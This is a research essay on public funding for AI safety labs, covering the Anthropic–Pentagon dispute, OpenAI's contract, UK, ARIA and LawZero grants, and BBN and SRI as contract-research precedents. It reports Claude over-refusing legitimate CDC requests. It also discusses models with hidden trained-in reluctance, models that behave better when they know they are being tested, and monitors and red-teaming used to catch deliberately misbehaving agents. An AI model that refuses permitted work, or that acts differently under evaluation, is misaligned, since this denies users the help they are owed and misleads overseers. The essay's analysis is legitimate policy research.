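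Anthropic also had the stronger technical argument about shutdowns. It can't access, change or switch off a model after delivering it to a classified system. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

That leaves the possibility that a future version will have a trained-in reluctance that the tests miss. The two judges in the majority had raised this in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The concern is fair, and AI safety researchers share it about models in general. But it applies just as much to a lab that keeps its reservations to itself, and Anthropic had at least stated its own. The Pentagon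 therefore had much weaker grounds for treating Anthropic as a threat than for buying elsewhere, which it had good reason to do.

The majority's reasoning could cause particular trouble for safety labs, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is a large part of their work and can count as manipulating the product under this ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what the government may treat as a risk.

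### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the same day as the ban on its rival Anthropic. It announced that it had secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans, much the same issues Anthropic had fought over. But according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

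One of the contract documents that the Pentagon released to The Intercept required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they turn down as few requests as possible. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, but that OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

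There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February to a contract version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. Neither side has released the correct text. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out everything under it. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party, though the documents came from the Pentagon.

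According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the labs' risk forecasts, takes the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. But the Pentagon may have wanted only to reduce unnecessary refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so reducing those refusals is sensible. Outsiders can't tell which kind of change the Pentagon wanted without knowing which requests it had in mind.

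Either way, the request concerned how a lab trains its models. A customer can influence safety work through such requests long before any public dispute. The public learned of this case only because a news site went to court.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's executives feared losing other business as well as the $150 million a year in Pentagon contracts. They predicted that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. Early on, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

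Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled by the third quarter. The forecasts could still have been right, because Lin blocked the most damaging measures within four weeks. The ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, which threatened billions of dollars, never took full effect. The exclusion from Pentagon systems stayed in place, but the contracts it put at risk were worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the March rate. According to Reuters, the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. It may well have grown faster without the dispute, but its growth shows that it could afford the loss.

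Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because the government provided a small share of its income. But that can't explain why only Anthropic refused, since the other labs were no more dependent on the Pentagon. OpenAI's prototype agreement was worth at most 2% of its revenue, and OpenAI signed. Google and xAI's parent, SpaceX, later agreed to "lawful operational use" as well.

Anthropic risked losing more than its direct government sales, because Hegseth had told Amodei on 24 February that the ban would extend to anyone affiliated with the department. If Rao's "multiple billions" meant $2 billion to $5 billion, the threatened loss was roughly 10% to 25% of annual revenue, based on the March rate of about $19 billion a year. Anthropic still refused, with $30 billion from a funding round that month to fall back on.

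### If one agency paid 5%, 50% or 90%

Suppose a lab earns and spends $2 billion a year, the earlier estimate of a follower lab's spending, and has $1 billion in the bank, enough for six months. One agency then stops paying, and the lab doesn't cut its spending. If the agency supplied a share *s* of the lab's income, the lab's other income has to grow by *s* / (1 − *s*) to replace it.

| Agency's share of income | Income lost per year | Growth needed in other income | How long the cash lasts |
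|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | 5% | 10 years |
| 50% | $1 billion | 100% | 12 months |
| 90% | $1.8 billion | 900% | Under 7 months |

If a lab loses a government customer that supplies 5% of its income, it has a bad quarter. At 50%, it has a year to double its other business, and it can't save much by shrinking if, like Anthropic, it has contracted for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. At 90%, it would have to increase its other income tenfold in about the time that Trump gave agencies to phase out Claude. In practice, it would have to accept the government's terms or find a backer to rescue it, who would also set terms.

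Lawsuits like Anthropic's would not save a lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income. When Lin blocked the ban in March, she said that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other providers by lawful means. A court can stop a government from punishing a company, but it will rarely make the government remain a customer. Anthropic's victory helped it a great deal because most of its income came from elsewhere. A lab with 90% of its income from the Pentagon could close before the court ruled, even if it went on to win every claim.

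Its managers would know this, so a dispute like Anthropic's would probably never happen there. They would drop the two exceptions during the first round of talks, or never propose them. Organisation theorists call this kind of power resource dependence, and it is hard to detect. A heavily dependent lab that never quarrels with its sponsor may agree with it, or may need the money too much to object.

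### Power without a contract

A sceptic could reply that none of this depends on contracts, because governments have power over every lab in their territory. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight. The legal site Lawfare describes the measure as a Commerce Department export ban, imposed because the government considered the technology too dangerous for foreign use. Anthropic understood the reason to be one reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report showed.

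The government needed no contract to issue that order, and Hegseth would not have needed one to use the Defense Production Act. There is no public proof that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, although Lawfare's commentators thought that Anthropic kept making an enemy of the White House for no good reason. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ban slowed the most safety-focused lab relative to its rivals and left developers unsure what they could release. Refusing public money therefore does not protect a lab from the state, which weakens the case for refusing it on grounds of independence alone.

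A contract still adds to the government's power. Officials can stop buying from a lab by letting an agreement run out, whereas they need a legal basis to suspend a model, and the lab can challenge it. The supply chain laws also apply to a lab through what it sells, although Anthropic would have been exposed to them without a contract of its own, because Palantir and others had built Claude into their systems. A government customer can also ask for changes to the product, as the Pentagon did with refusals, while a regulator would usually have to publish a rule.

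Constantin reports that a presidential memo from June also requires military suppliers to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or change a model that troops rely on. This answers Katsas's worry about sudden shutdowns, but a lab that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model it had supplied might have to ask permission before withdrawing or repairing it. The official deciding would have a reason to refuse if the flaw made the model more useful to the military.

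A contract also benefits the lab, which can write limits into it. An export order or a compulsory purchase leaves the lab little to negotiate. How much a lab can obtain depends on how badly the government wants its product. In April 2026, with the Pentagon designation still in force, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding and fixing security flaws. White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. A safety lab that sells research reports would have had much less to offer the government.

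## How much do governments spend on AI safety research, and could that support a lab?

Governments also fund safety research without expecting a product in return. In 2025 and 2026, the main programmes in Britain, Canada and Germany were worth about $350 million, spread over several years. That could support about two groups of a hundred researchers each, but it is far less than a lab needs to train its own models near the frontier.

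### Britain's sixty grants

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million (about $36 million) for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert review, and funded about one in thirteen of all applications.

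The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and researchers at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, an average grant would pay for one for 18 months. University salaries are lower, so the money suits a professor with a few students. The grants are too small for a lab with a hundred people and a budget of $50 million a year. Even if it won all 60, it would spend the money in under nine months.

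Grantees also have to spend money before they receive it. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that the AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, once a grantee has reported on its milestones, and considers an advance payment only in exceptional cases. Grants usually count as push funding, but these grantees have to cover the first month's salaries themselves. A university can do that easily, but a new nonprofit needs reserves, which it will probably have to get from donors.

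A lab also can't count on the next round of grants. The UK government's press release announcing the 60 grants, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said a second round was due to open in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute's website for *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A lab that had hired people in February because of the announcement would have needed another funder by the autumn.

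The institute's other grants are smaller. Its £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. In 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for an older programme, Computer Weekly reported. That programme supports 20 projects on what happens when AI fails inside systems such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids.

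Small grants are normal in this field, whoever pays. The AI Safety Fund gave a little over $5 million to 11 groups, or about $450,000 each, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, funded about $12 million of technical alignment work in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Even at its original size, the British fund was larger than Open Philanthropy's spending in the same area that year.

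### The lab that ARIA decided not to fund

Britain came closer to paying for a whole lab through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder that lets its programme directors change course quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to build a "gatekeeper" AI, which would use a mathematical model of, for example, an energy network to prove that the system controlling the network would stay within agreed safety limits. ARIA planned to give one nonprofit £18 million to do the machine learning, on condition that it had strong governance and security. It offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write their full proposals.

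In November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due, ARIA cancelled the competition. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. When he told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody, one of them suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

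ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy grids and clinical trials. Dalrymple became an adviser, and his technical deputy, Nora Ammann, took over. In May 2026 ARIA published a new plan centred on cybersecurity. It kept its contracts with the teams developing the underlying mathematics, so the teams that lost out were those waiting for the next award.

ARIA was probably right to cancel, because it would have been wasteful to spend £18 million on something that commercial labs were about to produce. But the same argument applies to any publicly funded lab that builds AI systems, because a frontier lab spends more than a thousand times that sum on research in a year. Such a lab has to choose work that the frontier labs will not do or cannot be trusted to do, and persuade its funder every year that this is still true.

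### What a government can order and check

These programmes mostly give grants. In procurement, the government specifies a deliverable and can reject work that doesn't meet the specification. Officials can defend that kind of spending more easily because it produces something they can point to, but only some safety research suits procurement.

The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the project's two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions "even when they are attempting to carry out such actions", and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

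A government could write a contract for much of the work on prevention. If it wants a monitor that watches an AI agent and blocks harmful actions, it can have a second team build an agent that misbehaves on purpose, and pay for the monitor only if it catches an agreed share of the attempts. A contract for an evaluation can name the model, the dangerous ability to look for and the number of trials. A contract for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can set the hours and the targets. The European Commission has put evaluation work of this kind out to tender to help it enforce the EU's AI Act.

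It is hard for a buyer to judge a red team's work, because a team that finds nothing may have tested a safe model or done a poor job. The buyer can check by hiding a known flaw in the system, but this only shows that the testers can find the kinds of flaws the buyer already knows about. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case even careful evaluators will overstate its safety.

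Nobody can yet write an acceptance test for a general solution to alignment, so a government can't yet order one, though it can fund people to look for it. A model that attempts nothing harmful during testing may be safe, or it may lack the ability or the opportunity to do harm. The AI Security Institute also warns that "methods that work for today’s models may not hold up tomorrow", and a government that paid on delivery would discover such a failure only after it had paid.

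Mathematical proof offers a partial way round the problem. With ARIA's tools, a developer would deliver software with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof. The proof covers every case, not just those somebody thought to test. But it is only as good as the specification, and no one knows how to express "does no harm" mathematically for a general-purpose AI. Specifying a firewall is much easier, and Dalrymple chose a formally verified firewall as the likely first demonstration. His reasons were the growing threat of cyberattacks and the need to have an effect sooner. Still, the change replaced a question the programme might never have answered with one where success is easy to recognise, and a lab that depends on procurement would be drawn towards the same kind of change.

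### LawZero

LawZero is the best current example of a lab trying to build safe AI without consumer products, and governments have promised most of its money. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit in June 2025. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that would reason from evidence without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero hopes to use it as a guardrail for other advanced models and as a tool for scientific discovery (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*).

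LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). LawZero says a Gates Foundation grant that summer raised the total to more than $35 million. It then won one of the 60 Alignment Project grants. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is on that project's advisory board, though expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the applications. Such overlap is common because the field is small, and the people qualified to advise a funder often run labs that apply to it.

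Large public funding came in 2026. In February the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to C$300 million (about US$220 million). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

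If the two governments pay the full amount, they will have supplied about 85% of the money LawZero has raised. That is close to the 90% case, in which a lab can hardly risk disagreeing with its funder, although having two government funders is safer than having one. The money may not last long, either. At $400,000 a person, 200 staff would cost $80 million a year, so $220 million would cover less than three years of salaries and leave nothing for computing.

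LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Having no shareholders removes much of the market pressure, but nonprofit status can't stop a government from letting LawZero's funding lapse.

Canada and Germany want technological independence as well as safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that investing in Scientist AI would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms". In February the two countries had launched an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, and their joint declaration listed work with LawZero as a possible project, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology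 Alliance* (2026). Their interest in sovereignty helps explain why LawZero could raise so much more than any Alignment Project grantee. It could cause trouble later if ministers decide that sovereignty requires a national competitor to ChatGPT, which LawZero was never meant to build.

### What the money adds up to

| Payer and programme | Sum | Period | Typical award | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
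| AI Security Institute and partners: Alignment Project | £27 million | Opened July 2025, grants announced February 2026 | £450,000 | Research on alignment and control |
| AI Security Institute: Challenge Fund | £5 million | Opened March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Research on misuse, safeguards and critical systems |
| AI Security Institute: systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Announced 2024 | 20 projects so far | Research on AI failures in wider society |
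| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Running, with changes of plan in 2025 and 2026 | Varies | Tools for proving that software is correct |
| Canada and Germany: LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Announced September 2026 | One award | Staff, offices and computing for one lab |

The British programmes come to £99.5 million, or about $133 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). With LawZero, the total is about $350 million. That total somewhat overstates public spending on safety, because companies and charities paid for part of the Alignment Project, and much of ARIA's programme now concerns ordinary cybersecurity.

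Over three or four years, $350 million is roughly $100 million a year. That would pay for two research groups at $50 million a year each, or one with a generous budget. It would cover 5% of the $2 billion a year that a follower lab needs, or about one day a year of a frontier lab's research. If governments paid the full $350 million at once, a follower lab would spend it in nine weeks and a frontier lab in about four days.

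American and EU money would raise the total. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds work on making military AI harder to attack. The National Science Foundation has given universities grants for research on safe machine learning, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with developers to test their models. But these bodies and the European Commission would together have to add $1.9 billion a year to pay for even one follower lab. Britain's main research funder, UKRI, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI of every kind over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. All of that money would cover only about a quarter of one follower lab's costs.

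Governments also pay for safety research by their own staff. The British science and technology department (DSIT) planned to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, and in October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). If the institute spreads the addition over the same four years, it will have about £90 million ($120 million) a year. That is more than all the outside programmes in the table are likely to pay out annually, combined, but it would fund only two or three research groups.

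### How the money changes the work

Short grants favour research that can report progress every month. A group whose idea may take five years to work, or may never work, has to break it into pieces that each look like a success, or pick a different idea. The Challenge Fund also asks for proposals that match the institute's priorities, and its staff help shortlisted applicants refine their proposals. This probably improves many of them, but it also means researchers learn what the institute wants before they have done any work.

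The British government's priorities have been moving towards national security. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* notes that the institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, changed its name early in 2025 to emphasise security. The new name by itself is weak evidence of a shift, since the Alignment Project, easily the institute's most direct support for alignment research, came a few months later. The later budgets are better evidence. In October 2026 the Treasury announced £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes, alongside the £120 million for the institute. ARIA had turned to cybersecurity in the spring, and the second alignment round had not opened.

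Much of this work is valuable, and AI has made both threats more urgent. But it mainly deals with people who use AI to do harm, whereas alignment research studies AI systems that might cause harm nobody intended. A lab founded to study alignment would currently find it easier to raise British public money for other work.

Outside evaluators have a different problem, because they depend on the agency that hires them for further work, and it may not welcome bad news about a company it relies on. The AI Security Institute, for example, needs the frontier labs' cooperation to test their models early. The October package also included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the new biosecurity lab, more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project. An evaluator who found a serious flaw in either company's model would be reporting it to a government that had just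 accepted a large gift from the two companies. The institute could reduce this pressure by letting its contractors publish without its approval.

In exchange, researchers get a good deal of independence from the labs. A professor with a government grant who finds that a frontier lab's main safety method fails can publish the result, while a lab employee would have to persuade the lab to publish it. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, made a similar case when the company joined the Alignment Project, saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

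OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. For-profit applicants have to accept extra terms that reflect the funders' requirements. But a company has much less influence over researchers when it gives to a common pool than when it pays them directly, because the institute runs the competition and a critic of OpenAI can apply like anyone else.

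Limited access to the models restricts this independence more than the source of the money does. The institute's own staff have priority access to leading models, but it offers grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models.

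## How have BBN and SRI International lived on government research contracts?

The American organisations BBN and SRI International have employed hundreds of researchers for decades, largely on government contracts. BBN, which two MIT professors founded in 1948, built the switching computers for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. SRI, a nonprofit that Stanford University's trustees founded in 1946, developed the computer mouse and did the research behind Apple's Siri. The two are probably the closest precedents for a safety lab without consumer products. Both have stayed small compared with a frontier AI lab, mainly because of how governments price research.

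### How a contract research firm earns its money

BBN's business is unusually well documented. *A Culture of Innovation* (Walden and Nickerson, 2011) collects chapters by nineteen long-serving employees, who are fond of the firm but frank about its finances. One of them, Frank Heart, who led the ARPANET team, explains that BBN hired bright people, expected them to find someone to pay for their research, and used the modest profits to try out products. Most corporate laboratories, he points out, instead spend money that the rest of the company earns from products.

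BBN had to win each job because it had no standing sponsor, unlike federally funded research centres, which contractors run for the government. Agencies advertised most new work so that any firm could bid. According to Heart, a firm that first heard of a project from the advertisement was usually far too late. BBN's senior researchers therefore stayed in touch with agencies, worked out what they might want next, and suggested things they ought to want. Even then, a less competent rival could win with an unrealistically low bid.

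BBN did most of its computing research for the government under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The firm estimates its costs and adds a fixed fee. The government then repays the actual costs and pays the fee in instalments. The fee stays the same whether the work costs more or less than estimated, but if it costs more, the government can either pay the extra or stop the work. This suits research because nobody knows beforehand how hard it will be.

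The price of a researcher's time had four parts:

- **Direct labour** is the pay and benefits of the people doing the work.
- **Overhead** covers offices, computers, support staff, and the time researchers spend writing proposals or waiting for the next contract.
- **General and administrative costs** cover management, lawyers, security and anything else that belongs to no particular project.
- **The fee** is the firm's profit.

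BBN charged a total of 2.5 to 3 times a researcher's salary, far more than a university would. To break even, a department had to charge about 70% of its researchers' time to paying contracts. Researchers spent the rest on proposals, marketing and a little research of their own. A department with one big contract could support another for a while, but one that kept missing the target had to cut staff or move people to part-time work.

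Living on government research contracts depends on honest time sheets. In 1980 the government charged BBN with fraud, alleging that it had altered time sheets between 1972 and 1978 to hide overcharging. The company paid a $700,000 fine, and two of its top financial officers received suspended sentences after a plea bargain.

### What a $100 million contract leaves

Suppose a firm wins a cost-plus contract with a total price of $100 million, all for researchers' time. It charges 2.75 times their salaries, in the middle of BBN's range, and earns a fee of 7% of its costs. It also spends 3% of its costs on independent research, which the government lets contractors include in their overhead.

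| Part of the price | Amount | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of the researchers on the contract | $36.4 million | The government, by specifying the work |
| Benefits, offices, administration and unpaid time | $54.3 million | The firm, but it needs nearly all of this to stay open |
| Independent research | $2.8 million | The firm |
| Fee | $6.5 million | The firm, after tax |

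After US federal corporate tax at the current 21% rate, about $5.2 million of the fee is left. Together with the money for independent research, the firm has $8 million to spend on work it chooses. That would pay 20 researchers $400,000 each for a year, or fund a little over two hours of research at a frontier lab.

A real firm might have less. Heart puts BBN's pre-tax profit on research at between nothing and 7 or 8%, and BBN sometimes gave up its fee to finish a job without asking the client for more money. A firm could also put more independent research into its overhead, but it would then have to charge more and would lose bids. US law caps the fee on this kind of research contract at 15% of estimated cost, so a contract worth $100 million in total would include a fee of at most $13 million before tax.

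Large equipment is harder still to pay for. When a contractor buys its own computers, the government repays the cost over the years as the machines wear out, so the contractor has to find the money first. If it borrows the money, it can't charge the government for the interest. The government normally owns any machine it pays for outright under the contract. A lab that wanted to buy $1 billion of chips for research nobody had ordered would need the free money from about 125 contracts like the one in the table.

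The remaining $92 million could pay for useful safety research if that is what the government ordered. Disagreement between the lab and the government about which research matters would be a problem. A firm would need about $25 billion of contracts a year to cover a follower lab's $2 billion a year with money it could spend as it liked.

### BBN: from concert halls to a defence company

BBN began as an acoustics consulting firm and moved into computing in the late 1950s. One of its psychologists, J. C. R. Licklider, wanted to explore how people might work directly with computers. According to the Good Science Project, which studies how to fund research better, BBN would let a talented researcher pick an interesting area and then look for a client to pay for it.

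BBN's great opportunity came in 1968, when ARPA, the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA, asked for bids to build a computer network. AT&T and IBM had not wanted to take part. BBN, which had about 600 employees, won a contract worth about $1 million and started work on 1 January 1969. It delivered the first switching computer to the University of California, Los Angeles, that September. BBN then did network research for more than two decades for ARPA, other agencies, and large banks and airlines.

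Running a network for paying customers took capital that research fees couldn't provide. In 1972 BBN created Telenet to sell network services to the public. BBN invested about $2 million by 1976, but outside investors put in $4.8 million and BBN's share fell from 80% to 37%. The telephone company GTE bought Telenet in 1979 with its own shares, and BBN recorded a gain of $12.2 million. In BBN's 1980 financial year, dividends on those shares made up $1.3 million of its $2.8 million net income.

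BBN used that money to expand into computers, software and network equipment, and later raised more from investors. Revenue rose from $47 million in 1980 to over $300 million in 1988. But selling products did not make BBN independent of the government, which was one of the main buyers. The biggest of these businesses sold heavily to the Defense Communications Agency, which cut its purchases sharply in 1989 as the Cold War ended. In 1993 BBN lost $32 million on revenue of $233 million and dismissed more than 300 people.

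BBN's last big venture was an internet service, BBN Planet. Its revenue grew from $7.9 million in 1994 to $73 million in 1996, but it needed more capital than BBN could supply. GTE bought the whole company in 1997 for nearly $690 million including debt, mostly for the internet business. That business later became a separate company, Genuity, which went bankrupt. Another firm bought it for $117 million in 2003.

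Revenue from BBN's research business held steady at $152 million to $164 million a year while BBN Planet was growing. In 2004 a group of private investors bought the research business from Verizon, GTE's successor. They included BBN's managers and In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The defence company Raytheon, now RTX, acquired BBN in 2009 for about $350 million and still owns it.

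BBN no longer publishes separate accounts, so its current revenue and the share that comes from government aren't public. Being part of a defence company gives its researchers a richer parent and an easier way to get their inventions used. BBN was already developing military products. In 2004 it designed a system that locates snipers by sound, and US and allied forces have since received more than 11,000 of these systems. A safety lab owned by a defence company would probably also find it easier to get its military work used, but the owner would probably be much less interested in its other work.

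### SRI: from Stanford to Siri

SRI's founders tried from the start to limit its dependence on the government. Stanford's president, Donald Tresidder, told its first director to avoid work that might conflict with the university's interests, particularly federal contracts that could attract political pressure. Within six months, the institute was seeking a contract from the Office of Naval Research on its own initiative, because it needed work and Stanford's professors were giving it little help.

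Two decades later, students protesting against the Vietnam War objected to Stanford's connection with military research. Stanford separated from SRI in 1970, which ended the university's responsibility for the work, but SRI continued the research. In 2013 the Department of Defense still supplied 63% of SRI's awards by value, and all government bodies together supplied about 90%.

SRI's contracts produced several advances in computing. Douglas Engelbart, whose early ideas the Air Force had helped to fund, led the group that developed the mouse and many features of modern on-screen interfaces. In 1966 the institute's new Artificial Intelligence Center began work on Shakey, the first mobile robot that could reason about its own actions. Siri came out of a later DARPA project on a software assistant. In 2007 SRI set up a separate company to develop Siri, which meant SRI could profit from a consumer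 product without having to run one. Apple bought the company in 2010.

SRI depends heavily on royalties. ProPublica's *Sri International*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, shows revenue of $437.9 million in 2024 and a surplus of $4.8 million, or about 1% of revenue. From 2015 to 2024, SRI took in about $4.2 billion and lost $11 million overall. Without royalties, and with the same costs, it would have lost money in every one of those years. Royalties are also erratic. They were $39 million in 2022, $4.5 million in 2023 and $32.8 million in 2024.

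The filings don't separate government contracts from other work, so the 2013 breakdown remains the best guide to the government's share. SRI's finances show that nonprofit status doesn't solve the problem of thin margins. A nonprofit lab doesn't have to pay shareholders, but this has helped SRI little because it has had almost no surplus to pay out.

### When the customer wanted something else

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research that had no direct and apparent connection to a specific military function. A year later Congress relaxed the rule to require only that the Secretary of Defense see a potential connection. But by then researchers and officials had learned to look for a military use in every proposal.

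The timing of the Mansfield Amendment doesn't fit the funding cuts of the 1970s very well, though histories of AI often blame it for them. ARPA began a large programme on speech understanding in 1971, after the amendment had passed, and BBN took part. The more lasting change was that ARPA increasingly wanted results it could use. SRI's work on Shakey ended in 1972, and some of its AI researchers turned to systems that would let naval officers question a database in ordinary English.

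ARPA's speech programme ended in 1976. In the history that Walden and Nickerson edited, John Makhoul, who worked in BBN's speech group, calls the following years "scrambling for work". The group compressed speech to send it over slow connections, made the voices of divers breathing helium easier to understand, reduced noise in fighter cockpits, and built a system to make one person sound like another. These projects kept the team together and used many of the same skills, but none was the general speech recognition the team had been working on.

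BBN's small budget for independent research also helped. In 1981 it funded a new way to identify speakers from their voices, and government contracts followed. A few years later the company paid for a related system that checked whether speakers were who they claimed to be. About 40 volunteers used it for six months to open a door at BBN's offices. The group then applied for outside money in 1986 but was turned down, partly because the agency thought the underlying method was too new.

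In 1984 ARPA started paying for speech recognition again, as part of its Strategic Computing programme. Its officials mostly distrusted statistics and gave the main contract to Carnegie Mellon University, which planned to write down the rules experts used to read speech patterns. BBN received one of several smaller contracts to try hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that learns from recordings how speech sounds vary. Within two decades, the leading speech recognition systems all used hidden Markov models.

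This episode supports both sides of the argument about contract research. ARPA chose the wrong main approach, and a lab that worked only on what ARPA preferred would have made the same mistake. But ARPA also paid for a cheap alternative, and after eight lean years BBN still had people who could deliver it.

More cuts followed in the late 1980s. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, was sceptical of much AI research and reduced its funding, particularly for expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the DARPA programme, that the agency commissioned the study but their contract ended before they had completed it.

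The main lines of research fared very differently:

| Research | What happened to the money | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Shakey the robot (SRI) | The project ended in 1972 | SRI later built other robots |
| Engelbart's interactive computing (SRI) | SRI sold the project to a computer company in the late 1970s | The ideas spread through other firms |
| Speech recognition (BBN) | ARPA stopped in 1976 and returned in the 1980s | It survived on related contracts |
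| Speech compression (BBN) | Funding ran out by 1991 | Industry took over a mature technology |
| Computer networks (BBN) | ARPA and many other clients paid for over 20 years | Research continued, while the equipment business shrank |

BBN's speech and network research lasted because people other than the original customer had a use for it. Some AI safety work has the same advantage, since a company as well as a defence ministry might pay for a monitor that catches an AI agent misbehaving. Research into why a model might deceive its operators has fewer buyers, and a contract lab that lost its only sponsor for that research would soon have to move its staff to other work.

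### Does government money change what an organisation does?

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the standard explanation of this kind of pressure in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. According to their theory, resource dependence, an organisation has to respond to whoever controls the resources it needs. The pressure is greatest when the organisation can't do without the resource, the supplier is free to give or withhold it, and no good alternative supplier exists.

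SRI easily meets the first condition, given how much of its work the Pentagon pays for. It largely meets the second, because an agency can decline to start another project. Whether it meets the third varies, because the Pentagon has many offices with their own budgets, and a team that loses one sponsor may find another, as BBN's speech researchers did. But all those offices want military uses, so changing sponsors does little to change the kind of work. Unlike Anthropic, SRI doesn't have enough other customers to pay most of its bills.

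According to the theory, organisations also try to escape dependence by finding new sources of income, merging with another organisation, or trying to influence the one they depend on. BBN tried all three. It started product companies, ended up inside larger firms, and encouraged agencies to want the research it hoped to do.

Studies of charities give a mixed picture of how much such dependence matters:

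- Chao Guo found in 2007, in a survey of about a hundred urban charities, that those relying more on government money were less likely to have strong boards that represented their communities.
- Bram Verschuere and Joris De Corte studied welfare organisations in Flanders and found that those more dependent on public money reported less freedom in their strategic decisions.
- Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz looked in 2004 for signs that government money discourages political activity, using a national sample of more than 1,200 religious congregations and a panel of nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul. They found none. Funding either made no difference or went together with more activity.

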